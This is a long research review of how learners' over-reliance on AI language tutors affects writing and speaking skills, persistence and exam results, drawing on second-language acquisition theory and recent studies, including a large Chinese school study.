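# Over-reliance on AI Tutors in Language Learning: Effects on Learners' Skills, Classroom Interaction and Teaching Methods

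## What AI language tutors do and how people learn a language

An AI language tutor is a large language model (LLM) that someone uses to learn or practise a language. LLMs are computer programs that learn the patterns of language from very large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and hold a conversation. The term "LLM tutor" covers both general chatbots that run on an LLM, such as ChatGPT, and apps designed for language teaching. A second language (L2) is any language a person learns after their first, even if it is their fourth. Much of the research concerns English as a foreign language (EFL), meaning English that people learn in places where few speak it day to day.

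Critics of these tools fear three effects. Learners may let the tools do the work that would have taught them the language, and be unable to write or speak it on their own. They may talk less with classmates, teachers and native speakers, since a chatbot is always available and they don't have to feel embarrassed in front of it. Teaching may become the same everywhere, as teachers draw their lessons from the same few models.

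Over-reliance means using AI for work that learners need to do themselves in order to learn, so that their performance depends on having it. Heavy use can be harmless under this definition. For example, someone who chats with a bot in Italian for an hour every night may rely on it only for company.

### What people use LLM tutors for

Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *New HEPI and Kortext Report*, surveyed 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates across all subjects for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. They found that 95% used AI in some form and 94% used generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, to help with assessed work. *Learner perceptions of AI-mediated affective support in L2 English learning* reports that 356 of 420 adult learners (85%) had used AI to deal with difficulties in learning English. Ohashi and colleagues asked 2,521 undergraduates in Japan only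 about ChatGPT, and about half had used it for language study.

Conversation is the use that most resembles working with a human tutor. The learner types or speaks, and the model replies in the language she is learning. She can ask it to play a waiter or a job interviewer, to keep to simple words, or to go back and start again. The British Council (2025), the UK's cultural and language-teaching body, has added AI speaking activities to its English courses, and learners can repeat these activities as often as they like before their next live lesson. In schools in England, AI speaking practice seems to be mainly for older pupils. *Language Trends England 2026*, an annual survey of language teachers (Collen, Finlayson and McKelvey, 2026), reports it particularly for pupils aged 16 to 18. Researchers have studied conversation less than writing. Of the 32 studies published between 2023 and January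 2026 that Kozlova reviewed in *Generative AI in Foreign Language Education*, 9 covered conversation or simulated dialogue and 18 covered feedback and revision in writing.

Correcting written work is the more ordinary use. The learner pastes in a paragraph and gets back a cleaner one, with or without reasons for the changes. In the same UK survey, 37% of undergraduates used AI to improve their writing in 2026, according to The Decoder. Learners vary a lot in how they use the corrections. For *Is Gen AI an editor or a revision tool?*, Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 first-year university students after an AI-assisted revision task in an English writing course. Some had simply accepted the model's suggestions, some had chosen among them, and some had questioned them. The sample is too small to show how common each habit is.

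A learner can also ask why French uses one past tense rather than another in a given sentence, or request ten sentences that show a word in use. Pegrum (2025), in *From revolution to evolution*, lists these uses along with revision quizzes and a role reversal in which the student teaches and the model acts as the pupil. He also describes Khanmigo, an LLM tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, which is designed to lead students towards answers step by step instead of giving them directly. The Japanese undergraduates used ChatGPT mainly for writing, vocabulary and grammar, so they probably used it mostly for explanation and correction.

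Learners also use models to translate or write for them, often starting from an idea in their first language. Of the 356 English learners who used AI, 80% used translation software, more than used any kind of chatbot, although some of that software long predates LLMs. Among UK undergraduates in 2026, 31% used AI for translation support and 56% used it to generate text, down from 64% in 2025. The 56% presumably includes both students who asked for a sample paragraph to study and students who handed the paragraph in. Pegrum draws a similar distinction. He thinks generative AI is potentially very valuable in a supporting role and potentially very problematic when it simply replaces what the teacher or student would have produced.

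Teachers use the same models to make reading texts, worksheets, quizzes and whole lesson plans. In early 2026, 28% of the state secondary schools that answered Collen and colleagues' survey reported regular use of AI in language teaching and another 54% reported occasional use, up from 12% and 52% a year earlier. Only around a quarter allowed or encouraged pupils to use it, up from 16%. Among teachers of all subjects, 61% used AI to create resources, 41% to plan lessons and 7% to mark, according to *State of education*, a poll of members of Britain's National Education Union (NEU). For *Exploring the Impact of Generative AI on Language Education*, Khabbazbashi, Galaczi and colleagues surveyed 386 language teachers across 70 countries in July and August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and 71% were already using generative AI in their teaching. People who volunteer for an online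 survey about AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues, so the true share was likely lower.

### How people learn a second language

Whether any of these uses helps or harms learners depends on how people learn a language, which linguists have long disagreed about.

Stephen Krashen, an American linguist, argued in *Principles and Practice in Second Language Acquisition* (1982) that people acquire a language by understanding messages slightly above their current level, which he called comprehensible input. A beginner in Spanish who knows *perro* (dog) and *come* (eats) sees a dog with a loaf, hears *el perro come pan*, and starts to acquire the word for bread. Krashen thought that grammar study and correction played a minor part, and that speech emerges by itself once a learner has understood enough. If he is right, an LLM tutor is close to ideal, because it can produce endless text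 at whatever level the learner asks for. Even letting the tutor write an essay for her would do little harm to her learning, provided she read and understood it.

In *The Role of Consciousness in Second Language Learning* (1990), Richard Schmidt argued that understanding is not enough and that learners have to notice a feature of the language before they can learn it. A learner can hear "she works" many times, understand it, and still say "she work" until she notices the final *s*. On this account, a correction that draws her attention to the *s* is much more useful than a paragraph corrected without comment.

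Merrill Swain came to a related view by studying Canadian schoolchildren who took their lessons in French. After years of these lessons, they understood French about as well as native speakers of their age, yet still made basic grammatical errors when they spoke and wrote. Since they had already received a huge amount of comprehensible input, Swain proposed in *Communicative Competence* (1985) that the missing element was output, the effort of producing the language. A listener can get the gist from a few key words, but a speaker has to choose every ending. Someone who easily understands "if I had known" may stall at the verb when she tries to say it, and discover that she does not know how to form it.

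Michael Long studied how two speakers interact, and he set out his position most fully in *The Role of the Linguistic Environment in Second Language Acquisition* (1996). Suppose a learner says he left his phone in the chicken. His friend asks, "In the chicken?", and he tries again and says "kitchen". Linguists use the term "negotiation of meaning" for the clarifying, checking and rephrasing that speakers do to repair a misunderstanding. Long argued that it helps learning because it connects the language a learner hears, and his attention to its form, to something he is trying to say at that moment.

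The friend's question is also a mild form of corrective feedback, which is any signal that a learner has made a mistake. When a pupil says "he go yesterday", the teacher can reply "Ah, he went yesterday", which linguists call a recast, or ask "He *what* yesterday?" and leave the pupil to correct the verb. Roy Lyster and Leila Ranta recorded lessons in French-immersion classrooms for *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (1997). More than half of the teachers' corrections were recasts, which are easy to let pass and were the least likely to get pupils to respond to the error.

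In Robert DeKeyser's view, language is a skill like typing or driving. A learner starts with a rule she can state, applies it slowly, and with a great deal of practice comes to apply it quickly and without thinking. A student of French may know that *aller* (to go) forms its past tense with *être* and still need five seconds to say *je suis allé*, but after some hundreds of attempts she can say it without pausing. For *Beyond Explicit Rule Learning* (1997), DeKeyser taught 61 adults the rules of a miniature invented language and had them practise for eight weeks. They got faster and more accurate along the same gradual curve that psychologists find for other skills. However, practice in understanding sentences that used a rule did little to help learners produce them, and vice versa. If DeKeyser is right, reading an AI model's excellent sentences will mostly make a learner better at reading.

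### Performing well and having learned

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a person can do during practice, from learning, which is a lasting change that shows up later and in other settings. The two differ more often than people expect. In *The Critical Importance of Retrieval for Learning* (2008), Jeffrey Karpicke and Henry Roediger had students learn the English translations of 40 Swahili words. Once a student had recalled a word correctly, some groups kept testing themselves on it, while others stopped testing and either restudied the word or dropped it. All the groups did equally well during the session. A week later, the students who had kept testing themselves recalled about 80% of the words, and the others recalled about a third. Every group had predicted it would remember about half.

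Those students had only a list of words to help them. An LLM tutor can help with the entire task, so the gap between performance and learning can be wider. A learner who could write only a halting paragraph alone can hand in a fluent page with the tutor's help, and nobody can tell from reading it how much of the work is hers. Judging by the Swahili experiment, her own impression is not a reliable guide either.

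This is why it is important to test learners without AI after a period of learning with or without it. Coursework marks cannot show what learners can do unaided when 94% of undergraduates use generative AI to help with assessed work, and neither can surveys of learners' confidence or motivation. Given DeKeyser's result, the test should also use the skill in question, since a grammar quiz would reveal little about speech. Kozlova found that much of the research measured immediate outcomes, such as quiz scores or how engaged participants felt, and that few studies looked at whether gains lasted or carried over to new situations. The studies that tested learners without AI are the best evidence of what they have gained or lost.

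### Losing a skill and never building one

People often use "deskilling" to mean either losing a skill or never building one, but strictly it means only losing one. An engineer who used to write her own emails in English, has let a chatbot write them for three years, and now struggles to write one alone has been deskilled. A fifteen-year-old who has used a chatbot for every piece of English homework never built the skill. Learners mostly risk never building a skill, since they are still acquiring the language. Deskilling is mostly a risk for teachers, who already know how to plan a lesson or explain a tense and may stop doing it. There are exceptions, such as the advanced learner who loses writing skill through lack of practice and the newly trained teacher who has never planned a lesson without AI.

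Showing that a learner has lost a skill takes different evidence from showing that she failed to build one. For a lost skill, the learner must score worse on an unaided test after using AI than she did on one before. For a skill she failed to build, a researcher needs a comparison group that learned over the same period without AI, or with AI in a more limited role, because the learner's own score may well still rise. If she gains five points over a term and similar classmates who did their own writing gain ten, the AI has reduced her progress by five points, and she will not notice because her own score has risen.

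### Who worries and who does not

Many language teachers use the tools themselves but are still concerned about them. Teachers who responded to Collen and colleagues mentioned over-reliance, academic integrity, and pupils handing in work beyond their language proficiency. One teacher, whose school discourages pupils from using AI, said it tends to give them answers when they need to develop skills.

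Some applied linguists object on broader grounds. In *Considering Generative AI in Language Education in HE*, Harsch, Müller-Karabil and Buschmann-Göbels (2025), who work at a university language centre in Bremen, argue that learning a language is a human activity at its core and that people should not outsource it. They would still let technology take over some drilling and feedback on form to free teachers' time. They borrow a comparison from the linguist Richard Kern, who likens giving one's language tasks to a machine to "an athlete hiring someone to do their workout".

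*AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (The Star, 2026) reports that some of the UK undergraduates said AI left them more time for critical thinking, while others said it did their thinking for them. Both groups may be describing their own experience accurately.

*Can generative AI really improve language learning?*, which summarises an analysis of 51 studies, reports the strongest gains in writing and speaking. The effects were especially strong when learners used the tools on their own outside class, where a critic would expect the most over-reliance. Kozlova's review also reports gains in writing but describes those in speaking as limited or inconsistent.

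## How handing work to the AI removes practice

Writing a paragraph in a second language takes several steps, each of which exercises a different skill. Psychologists call it "offloading" when someone hands a mental step, such as recalling a word or checking a verb ending, to a tool. An LLM tutor can take over one step or all of them, so the harm depends largely on which steps the learner hands over and whether she still needs to practise them.

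### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose Lucía, a Spanish speaker with intermediate English, has to write a paragraph on whether her city should close its centre to cars. She first has to decide what to say, which she can do in Spanish. She thinks the buses are too slow and the shops would lose customers.

Next she has to recall the words. She wants to say *atasco* (traffic jam) but remembers only "traffic". She may search her memory until "jam" comes back, or give up and write "the cars are stopped". The search is slow but useful, since students in Karpicke and Roediger's study remembered Swahili words best when they had kept recalling them.

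Then she builds sentences, such as "The people depends of the car", which follows the Spanish, where *la gente* takes a singular verb and *depender* takes *de*. Choosing the verb ending and the preposition is the kind of effort that Swain thought learners needed.

A learner rereads her paragraph and notices that "people depends" is wrong. She misses the error in "depends of" because she has never learned that English uses "on" here. She then corrects the verb, moves the sentence about buses to the start and cuts a repetition.

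Writing in a foreign language takes time, especially for beginners. In *Guiding Effortful Learning With ChatGPT in University EFL Writing* (Black and Underwood, 2026), seven first-year university students in Japan wrote reports of 120 to 150 words at home without AI. A first draft took them an hour and 37 minutes on average, so a learner would understandably want help.

If Lucía asks the tutor for the whole paragraph, she practises none of these steps. She can still learn by reading the result properly before handing it in, as Krashen would expect.

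A learner who writes her paragraph in Spanish and has the tutor translate it gets hardly more practice in English than if she had asked for the whole text. The ideas and their order are hers, and she may well feel that she wrote it, but she could already organise a paragraph in Spanish.

If a learner writes in English and has the tutor correct her draft, she still recalls the words and builds the sentences, but the tutor finds and fixes the errors. From a correction such as "People depend on their cars", she can learn a preposition she had never learned before. She has to compare the two versions to notice it, though, and some of the students Zhang and colleagues interviewed simply accepted the changes.

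The tutor could also say only that the second sentence has a verb error and a preposition error. Lucía would then correct the verb from memory and look up the preposition, so the only practice she would miss is finding the errors herself.

| Step | AI writes the paragraph | AI translates her draft | AI corrects her draft | AI gives a hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding ideas | AI | Lucía | Lucía | Lucía |
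| Recalling English words | AI | AI | Mostly Lucía | Lucía |
| Building English sentences | AI | AI | Lucía | Lucía |
| Noticing errors | AI | AI | AI | Shared |
| Revising | AI | AI | AI | Lucía |

Correction is riskier than it looks in the table, because a learner who expects it may take less care from the start. Peggy, a student in Taiwan, said she started paying less attention to spelling because she knew ChatGPT would work out what she meant despite her typos. She then often found that she was forgetting how to spell.

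### Which steps students hand over

For *Distributed agency in AI-assisted L2 writing*, Chen and Liu (2026) followed Peggy and 12 other English majors, all upper-intermediate or advanced, through a 36-week academic writing course. The course required AI for reviewing drafts and made it optional for writing them, and all 13 students used ChatGPT for both. Chen and Liu collected their drafts, chat logs and written reflections.

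Between them, the students handed every step on Lucía's list to ChatGPT. May asked it for possible topics. Ko had it summarise her sources and compare them in a table. Julian, who found it hardest to express himself in English, had it turn his thoughts into sentences. Jack put rough drafts through three to five rounds of revision with it and said that it could fix problems he could not identify himself.

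Sometimes neither the student nor ChatGPT caught the problem. ChatGPT told Esther that her introduction followed the standard model for research papers, but her teacher found that it did not. Jack asked it to check an argumentative essay that misrepresented the opposing side, and it praised the essay. Newer models probably make such mistakes less often, but a student who has never learned to check an argument cannot tell when a model makes one.

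In the first semester of Chen and Liu's study, most of the 13 students said they were fully in control of their writing. By the end of the second, nine were worried about becoming reliant on AI. One student, Peggy, at first drafted everything herself and asked AI only specific questions; later she said she was asking it for advice too often and getting lazy. These are the students' own accounts, and one of the two researchers was their teacher. The study did not test them without AI, so it is better evidence of which steps the students handed to AI than of how much skill they lost.

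### Better essays without more knowledge

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, compared different kinds of help in a randomised experiment. In mid-2023 they recruited 117 university students who had English as a second language. The students spent two hours reading English texts about AI and teaching and writing an essay on education in 2035, then one hour revising it. The groups differed only in the help they had during that last hour. Thirty-five students could consult ChatGPT, 25 could chat with a human expert in academic writing, and 27 had software that gave feedback on spelling, grammar, style and structure. The other 30 had no extra help. The researchers had set up ChatGPT to give advice and not to write the essay.

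The ChatGPT group's essays improved by about two marks more than those of any other group, including the one with the human expert. Some students had pasted ChatGPT's example sentences into their essays, so part of the gain was ChatGPT's own writing. Within a day, everyone took a ten-question test on AI in education and another on AI in healthcare, the second to check whether they could apply what they had read to a new subject. The groups did about equally well on both.

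This is weaker evidence that AI stops students from learning than people often claim. The tests covered the subject of the reading, and nobody measured whether the students' English had improved. All the groups had done the main reading under the same conditions, so one hour of different help was unlikely to produce a clear difference in their scores on a ten-question test. The ChatGPT group also learned no less than the students who had no help.

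Fan and colleagues logged students' clicks, page views and keystrokes while they revised their essays. Students with ChatGPT tended to repeat a cycle of changing the text, asking ChatGPT and judging the result. Students without help moved more between their essay, the reading texts and the task instructions. Those helped by a human expert also went back to the reading texts, so getting help does not by itself stop students from using their sources. Only the group with feedback software checked their essays against the marking criteria more often than the group without help.

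Fan and colleagues use the term "metacognitive laziness" for letting AI plan, monitor and judge one's own work. Their data only partly support the idea. The ChatGPT group planned and monitored about as often as the students without help, and looked at the instructions and marking criteria more often. But their actions followed a different order, repeatedly returning to ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure laziness directly.

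### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when AI help suddenly stops. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each, one group solved a series of problems with an AI assistant and the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem.

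| Experiment | Recruited | Solved: had used AI | Solved: worked alone | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: worked alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants could easily solve three with AI, so more of them remained in the AI group than in the group without AI. The second experiment instead screened participants with a pretest taken without AI, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6, or about 0.2 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much scores vary between people). The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

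How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of the people given AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked alone. The remaining 12% said they had not used the assistant, and they solved 89%. The groups had scored similarly on the pretest. But they had chosen how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less willing to work to begin with.

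Nobody in these experiments was learning a language. Even the reading experiment used practice questions for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each session lasted about a quarter of an hour, the test came immediately afterwards, and participants earned the same whether they tried or not. Still, solving fractions resembles learning Lucía's verb endings in that people get better at both by repeatedly applying a rule, and participants who asked for answers skipped that practice.

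### How dependence can feed itself

Liu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that getting answers in seconds changes how long people expect a task to take. Working alone would then feel harder, making them more likely to ask the AI again. The researchers also think people who never struggle with a task do not find out what they are capable of.

Lucía might get into the habit of having the tutor correct her paragraphs. Because it returns them in seconds, forty minutes of writing begins to feel too long, and she stops rereading her drafts. Her marks rise and she thinks her English is improving. Then she has to write something in class without a laptop, gets stuck on a simple sentence and decides that she cannot write in English. The next time she has homework, she asks for help before trying, and because she has had less practice, she needs the help more.

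There is evidence for several parts of this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after having access to AI, and varied the cost of each request for help. People asked more often when the cost was lower, and asking an LLM tutor costs a learner almost nothing. Those who had requested help did worse once it was gone. Their assisted scores also overestimated how well they would do alone, which is the mistake Lucía makes about her marks.

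The evidence on confidence is harder to interpret. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 native English speakers wrote an argumentative essay with an LLM. At every turn, they rated their confidence that they could do the task alone and their trust in the model. On a seven-point scale, confidence fell by about 0.12 points per turn and trust rose by about 0.11. 28% of the writers ended at least two points less confident than they began. Another 11% lost that much but recovered, and most of the rest stayed about level.

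The writers who lost confidence asked the model to edit their text more often than those whose confidence stayed level. Those who regained confidence asked for feedback more often than those whose confidence kept falling. This could mean that having text rewritten undermines confidence, but it could equally mean that people who were losing confidence turned to the model to take over. Confidence also fell less among people who trusted the model more, so trust in the tool does not simply replace trust in oneself.

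Some kinds of AI help may be worse for confidence than others. According to *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), writers who had AI help with ideas gained the most confidence between two sessions, and only those who had help with sentences lost any. All five of them did, but with groups this small the pattern is only a hint.

Other learners become more confident. Ko, in the Taiwanese course, said that ChatGPT's steady approval made her feel able to complete tasks she had thought too hard for her. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of university students in which frequent use raised both their confidence and their dependence on the technology. Learners may have separate beliefs about what they can do with the tutor and what they can do alone, which would explain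 both results. The first belief can grow stronger while the second weakens, and either change gives them a reason to ask for help. May, Ko's classmate, said that ChatGPT had left her confused about which abilities were really hers.

Nobody has yet tracked L2 learners through the whole cycle with measurements at each stage. The closest is the account of Peggy's year. Her classmate Ben, by contrast, moved away from dependence. He began relying on ChatGPT for solutions towards the end of the first semester, then decided that its sentences were diluting his own voice. He started asking it to explain differences between synonyms and point out weak logic, wrote down what he learned and deliberately used it in his next essay. His average mark rose from 85 to 94. He had ChatGPT throughout, so the marks do not show how well he wrote alone, but his case shows that dependence is not inevitable.

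### Weaker and stronger learners

Beginners have more to gain from help in the short run, because they can produce little without it. Susanto, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *The Crutch or the Ceiling?*, studied texts by 90 secondary pupils in Hong Kong who were learning English as a foreign language. Between April and December 2022, 44 of them wrote stories with early language models that could supply only one or a few sentences at a time. From December 2022 to June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the other 46 wrote feature articles with much stronger chatbots that could produce a complete article. The pupils highlighted any text the AI had written or substantially changed. Two markers scored the work out of 15 for content, language and organisation.

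The best pupils scored about the same whether they used newer or older chatbots. Among the lower-ranked pupils, those with the newer chatbots often scored nearly twice as high as those with the older ones, and they gained most in content. Susanto and colleagues conclude that stronger models help weaker writers most and can partly hide their weakness.

The comparison has two serious problems. One group wrote stories and the other wrote articles, so some of the difference may come from the type of writing. The researchers also ranked pupils by the scores of their AI-assisted texts, with no separate measure of writing ability, so a "weaker writer" could be a capable pupil who used the tool carelessly.

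Susanto and colleagues also found that the more AI text a composition contained, the lower the markers tended to score it. Pupils who struggled may have used more AI text, so this does not show that it made their writing worse. However, when the researchers sorted the compositions by how much AI text they contained, they saw no clear pattern in the scores. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so a pupil who pasted in a whole AI-written article today would probably be much harder to tell from a strong writer. The researchers did not measure whether the pupils learned English.

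Black and Underwood's seven students show more directly how proficiency affects the use of AI. All were at A1, the lowest of the six levels on the European scale. Three times in a semester, they wrote a first draft alone, revised it with prompts that told ChatGPT to help them find and fix their own errors, and later reproduced the text from memory in class. They found vocabulary and grammar hard but had little trouble with ideas or the topic.

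The two strongest writers asked ChatGPT questions or applied its feedback themselves. The weaker ones relied more on it to correct or translate their text, and increasingly so as the semester went on, though they still said they valued writing their own drafts. They were also increasingly tired, and all but one of the seven slept only five or six hours a night. The exception, one of the weakest writers, kept up a steady effort and relied less on AI. With so few students, it is impossible to separate the effects of low proficiency from those of exhaustion, and the two probably make each other worse, since a beginner needs more time for the same homework.

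Less confident learners may be at similar risk. In *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025), vocational students with weaker academic backgrounds and lower confidence were the most likely to become dependent on an AI study assistant, and the students' results did not improve.

### When offloading frees attention

Defenders of AI tutors reasonably reply that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, so a learner struggling to spell every word has little attention left for her argument. If the tutor handles the spelling, she can work on something harder. Teachers already allow dictionaries for the same reason.

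Yan and colleagues accept that offloading can free up working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind while thinking, but they point out that people do not necessarily use the freed attention for anything difficult. In a study they cite, students who researched a scientific controversy with ChatGPT found the work less demanding than students who used a search engine, but reasoned less well about it.

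The reply is most convincing for learners who already have the skill they are handing over and put the saved effort into one they lack. An advanced writer who can spell reliably loses little by letting a tutor catch typos while she works out how to answer an objection. Ben seems to have used the time this way. Peggy, whose English was upper-intermediate, found that her spelling got worse, so even a skill a learner already has needs some practice.

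Handing work to AI can also remove practice outside language learning. Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that AI can replace a person's practice or add to it, and that two people's assisted work can look the same even though only one of them has built the skill. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people who put in more independent effort while AI was available gained more ability.

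The argument for handing work to AI mostly fails when beginners hand over English words and sentences, because those are what they are trying to learn. They can more safely hand over work that is not part of the language lesson. Black and Underwood tried this with a second-year class at about elementary to intermediate level. The students had to find reliable sources before writing, and the teachers gave them a ChatGPT prompt that asked for a short list of sources with quotations. Of the 12 students who answered the final survey, 11 said it made the assignment slightly easier. Nine still found the search too slow, and half still had trouble understanding the English sources, so they still had reading practice to do.

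The same tool can therefore be a reasonable choice for one learner and a bad one for another. A beginner could ask for three arguments about cars in the city centre, in Spanish if necessary, and write every English sentence herself. An advanced student preparing for a debate would do better to find her own arguments and let the tutor check her prepositions.

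## What learners can do when the AI is taken away

Fan and colleagues tested their students within a day of the ChatGPT session, and Liu and colleagues tested theirs straight away. Someone who uses an LLM tutor for a year could end up much worse or much better off than those results suggest. A few researchers have followed learners for weeks or years and then tested them without AI. The largest of these studies found a steep fall in exam marks among Chinese schoolchildren. Several small studies of writing classes found no difference or a gain, though some of them have serious flaws.

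### Better homework and worse exams

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils, 90% of the secondary pupils in one county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked them when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then, mostly through Chinese apps such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The bureau also supplied their marks in monthly closed-book exams, their weekly homework marks, and the time between opening each homework assignment online and handing it in.

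Pupils decided for themselves whether and when to start using AI, so simply comparing users with non-users could mislead. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. For pupils who started in October 2024, for example, they took the change in marks between September 2024 and a later month and subtracted the change over the same months among pupils who never took up AI. If the users' marks went from 100 to 82 while the others' went from 100 to 101, the estimated effect would be −19. This works only if both groups' marks would have changed by the same amount without AI. Before the users started, the two groups' marks were almost identical and changed in parallel.

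Six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks were 18% higher, and an assignment took them about 45 minutes instead of 64. But their monthly exam marks were 20% lower. Exam marks fell gradually over about six months, probably because pupils needed time to learn the apps and because gaps in their knowledge accumulated.

The high school and university entrance exams showed losses of 24% and 18%, but only among pupils who had used AI for two years or more. These exams cover several years of work, so a pupil who starts using AI a few months before the exam has already learned most of the material.

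The losses differed by subject. English was the only foreign language in the study.

| Subject | Pupils who used AI for it | Change in monthly exam marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 30–40% | −9% |
| English | 55% | −17% |
| Maths | 66% | −22% |
| Social sciences | 30–40% each | −27% |

Results in Chinese, which the pupils use all day, fell least. The social sciences fell most even though fewer pupils used AI for them, which does not quite fit the idea that handing over homework caused the losses. Perhaps those subjects depend more on memorising, or pupils who stopped working properly in one subject also did so in others. The study also counts anyone who used AI for any subject as a user, so the English figure includes many pupils who never used it for English. The loss among those who did may have been larger.

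### Who lost and who did not

Strömberg and colleagues could not see what pupils typed into the apps, so they looked at homework times. Pupils without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished faster than that, and half took less than 45 minutes. Including pupils who had only recently started using AI, 58% finished in under 50 minutes. The pupils who finished quickly had very high homework marks and very low exam marks. The researchers conclude that these pupils were getting AI to do much of their homework.

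Other users still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment and scored about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. Their homework marks were higher than the non-users', which suggests that they did use AI for homework. They had not been unusually good pupils beforehand. Pupils who reported up to an hour of use a week lost about 5% in exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost about 30%.

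Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued on social media that AI is not really the problem, since its users did as well or better after adjusting for study time. The newsletter essay *the 50 percent problem* objects that this adjustment removes the study's main finding. The objection is statistically correct, because if AI harms pupils by shortening the time they spend working, comparing pupils who worked equally long leaves out that harm.

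Richards's point is still useful to a learner deciding what to do, because it suggests that having the app does little damage if she keeps working. But few pupils who used AI worked as long as the most diligent non-users. David Strömberg told the essay's author that only 20 AI users had ever spent 75 minutes or more on homework, and each did so in only one month. More than five months after starting, only four ever spent more than 65 minutes.

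The pupils who kept to normal homework times may also differ in ways the records do not show. They may have had closer parental supervision or been better at using AI to learn. If so, telling other pupils to spend longer on homework might not give them the same results.

### How far to trust the Chinese result

The 20% fall in monthly exam scores is equivalent to 1.4 standard deviations (SD). In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes praises the study but calls the effect extraordinarily large by the standards of education research. He notes that a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria produced a gain of 0.31 SD.

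Part of the gap comes from measuring the loss in standard deviations (SD). Strömberg and colleagues averaged each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects. These averages vary less from pupil to pupil than marks in a single subject, because a pupil's good and bad subjects partly cancel out. Dividing the same fall by a smaller spread gives a bigger number. In maths alone the loss was 0.84 SD, and the same calculation for English gives about 0.7, which is still very large. In percentage terms, the loss is close to the 17% drop in maths marks that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found in an experiment with Turkish high-school students.

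The loss also looks too big for the amount of work that pupils skipped. AI cut their homework by 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5–6% of the 42 to 44 hours they spent studying. Strömberg and colleagues offer two plausible explanations, but measured neither. Homework may be worth more than other study because it makes pupils practise recalling what they have learned, as Karpicke and Roediger's students did with Swahili words. Pupils who hand over weekend homework to AI probably also hand over smaller tasks during the week.

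Another possibility is that something else went wrong in a pupil's life and caused both the AI use and the lower marks. Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China. Their children's marks often fall, and the children might well turn to an app for help. The researchers reply that only five pupils without AI ever had their marks fall by more than 20% over six months, so events like this cannot account for most of the loss. Demombynes agrees that they probably explain little of it.

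Classroom teachers wrote and marked the monthly exams and might have changed them as AI spread, so the researchers also looked at county-wide exams, in which every pupil in a year group sat the same paper. AI users' marks on these exams fell by about 23%. The researchers found no sign that pupils without AI did worse when more of their classmates used it.

The starting dates are the weakest data. Teachers told pupils to look up when they had registered with each app, but nobody checked whether they did. If a recorded date was too late, marks would appear to fall before the pupil started, but the researchers saw no such early fall. If it was too early, the fall would look slower than it was, but its eventual size would not change.

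The earliest start dates are harder to accept. Some pupils said they had started in September or October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November and before Doubao launched in August 2023. Strömberg and colleagues say only that the AI systems available then were more limited and that some Chinese students got round the country's ban on GPT. Yet the estimated loss was largest among the earliest starters, at around 25% after five months. Either a much weaker tool lowered marks more than its successors did, or some pupils misremembered when they started, or something else lowered their marks.

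This affects one of the study's more hopeful findings. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025, and the researchers suggest that pupils or teachers are adapting. The loss shrank by a similar amount when they followed only the pupils who had started in October 2022, but those pupils' start dates are the most doubtful. The long-run losses on the entrance exams have a similar weakness, because a pupil who sat an exam in June 2025 after two years of AI use must have started by June 2023, when few pupils were using it.

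The study also covers a single county, where classes have 50 to 60 students and assigned homework takes seven to nine hours a week. The results probably apply best to other teenagers with a lot of compulsory homework. Adults who choose to learn a language have less reason to have a chatbot do their exercises.

These doubts are more about the size of the loss than whether it happened. Heavier users lost more, the county-wide papers gave a similar result, and pupils without AI almost never had such falls. It is reasonable to believe that self-directed AI use lowered these pupils' English exam marks, but the 17% estimate may be too high.

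### Why a fall can go unnoticed

Teachers could miss a loss this large. They normally use homework to see who is struggling, but among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher marks tended to do worse in exams. Most secondary teachers also see a pupil in only one subject, where marks fall by a fifth over six months in about 4% of the monthly records of pupils without AI. An English teacher would therefore have little reason to suspect anything unusual.

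Pupils see all their own marks, but the decline is gradual and they may blame something else. Learners' own judgements are no better a guide to their writing. In *How Generative AI Affects Chinese College Students' English Academic Writing Skills*, Li surveyed 93 undergraduates about their AI use over the past week. The heaviest users rated their English academic writing at 3.47 out of 5, and the lightest at 3.01. The heaviest users also felt more dependent on AI. About two-thirds of all students expected their work to take longer if they had to go a week without AI.

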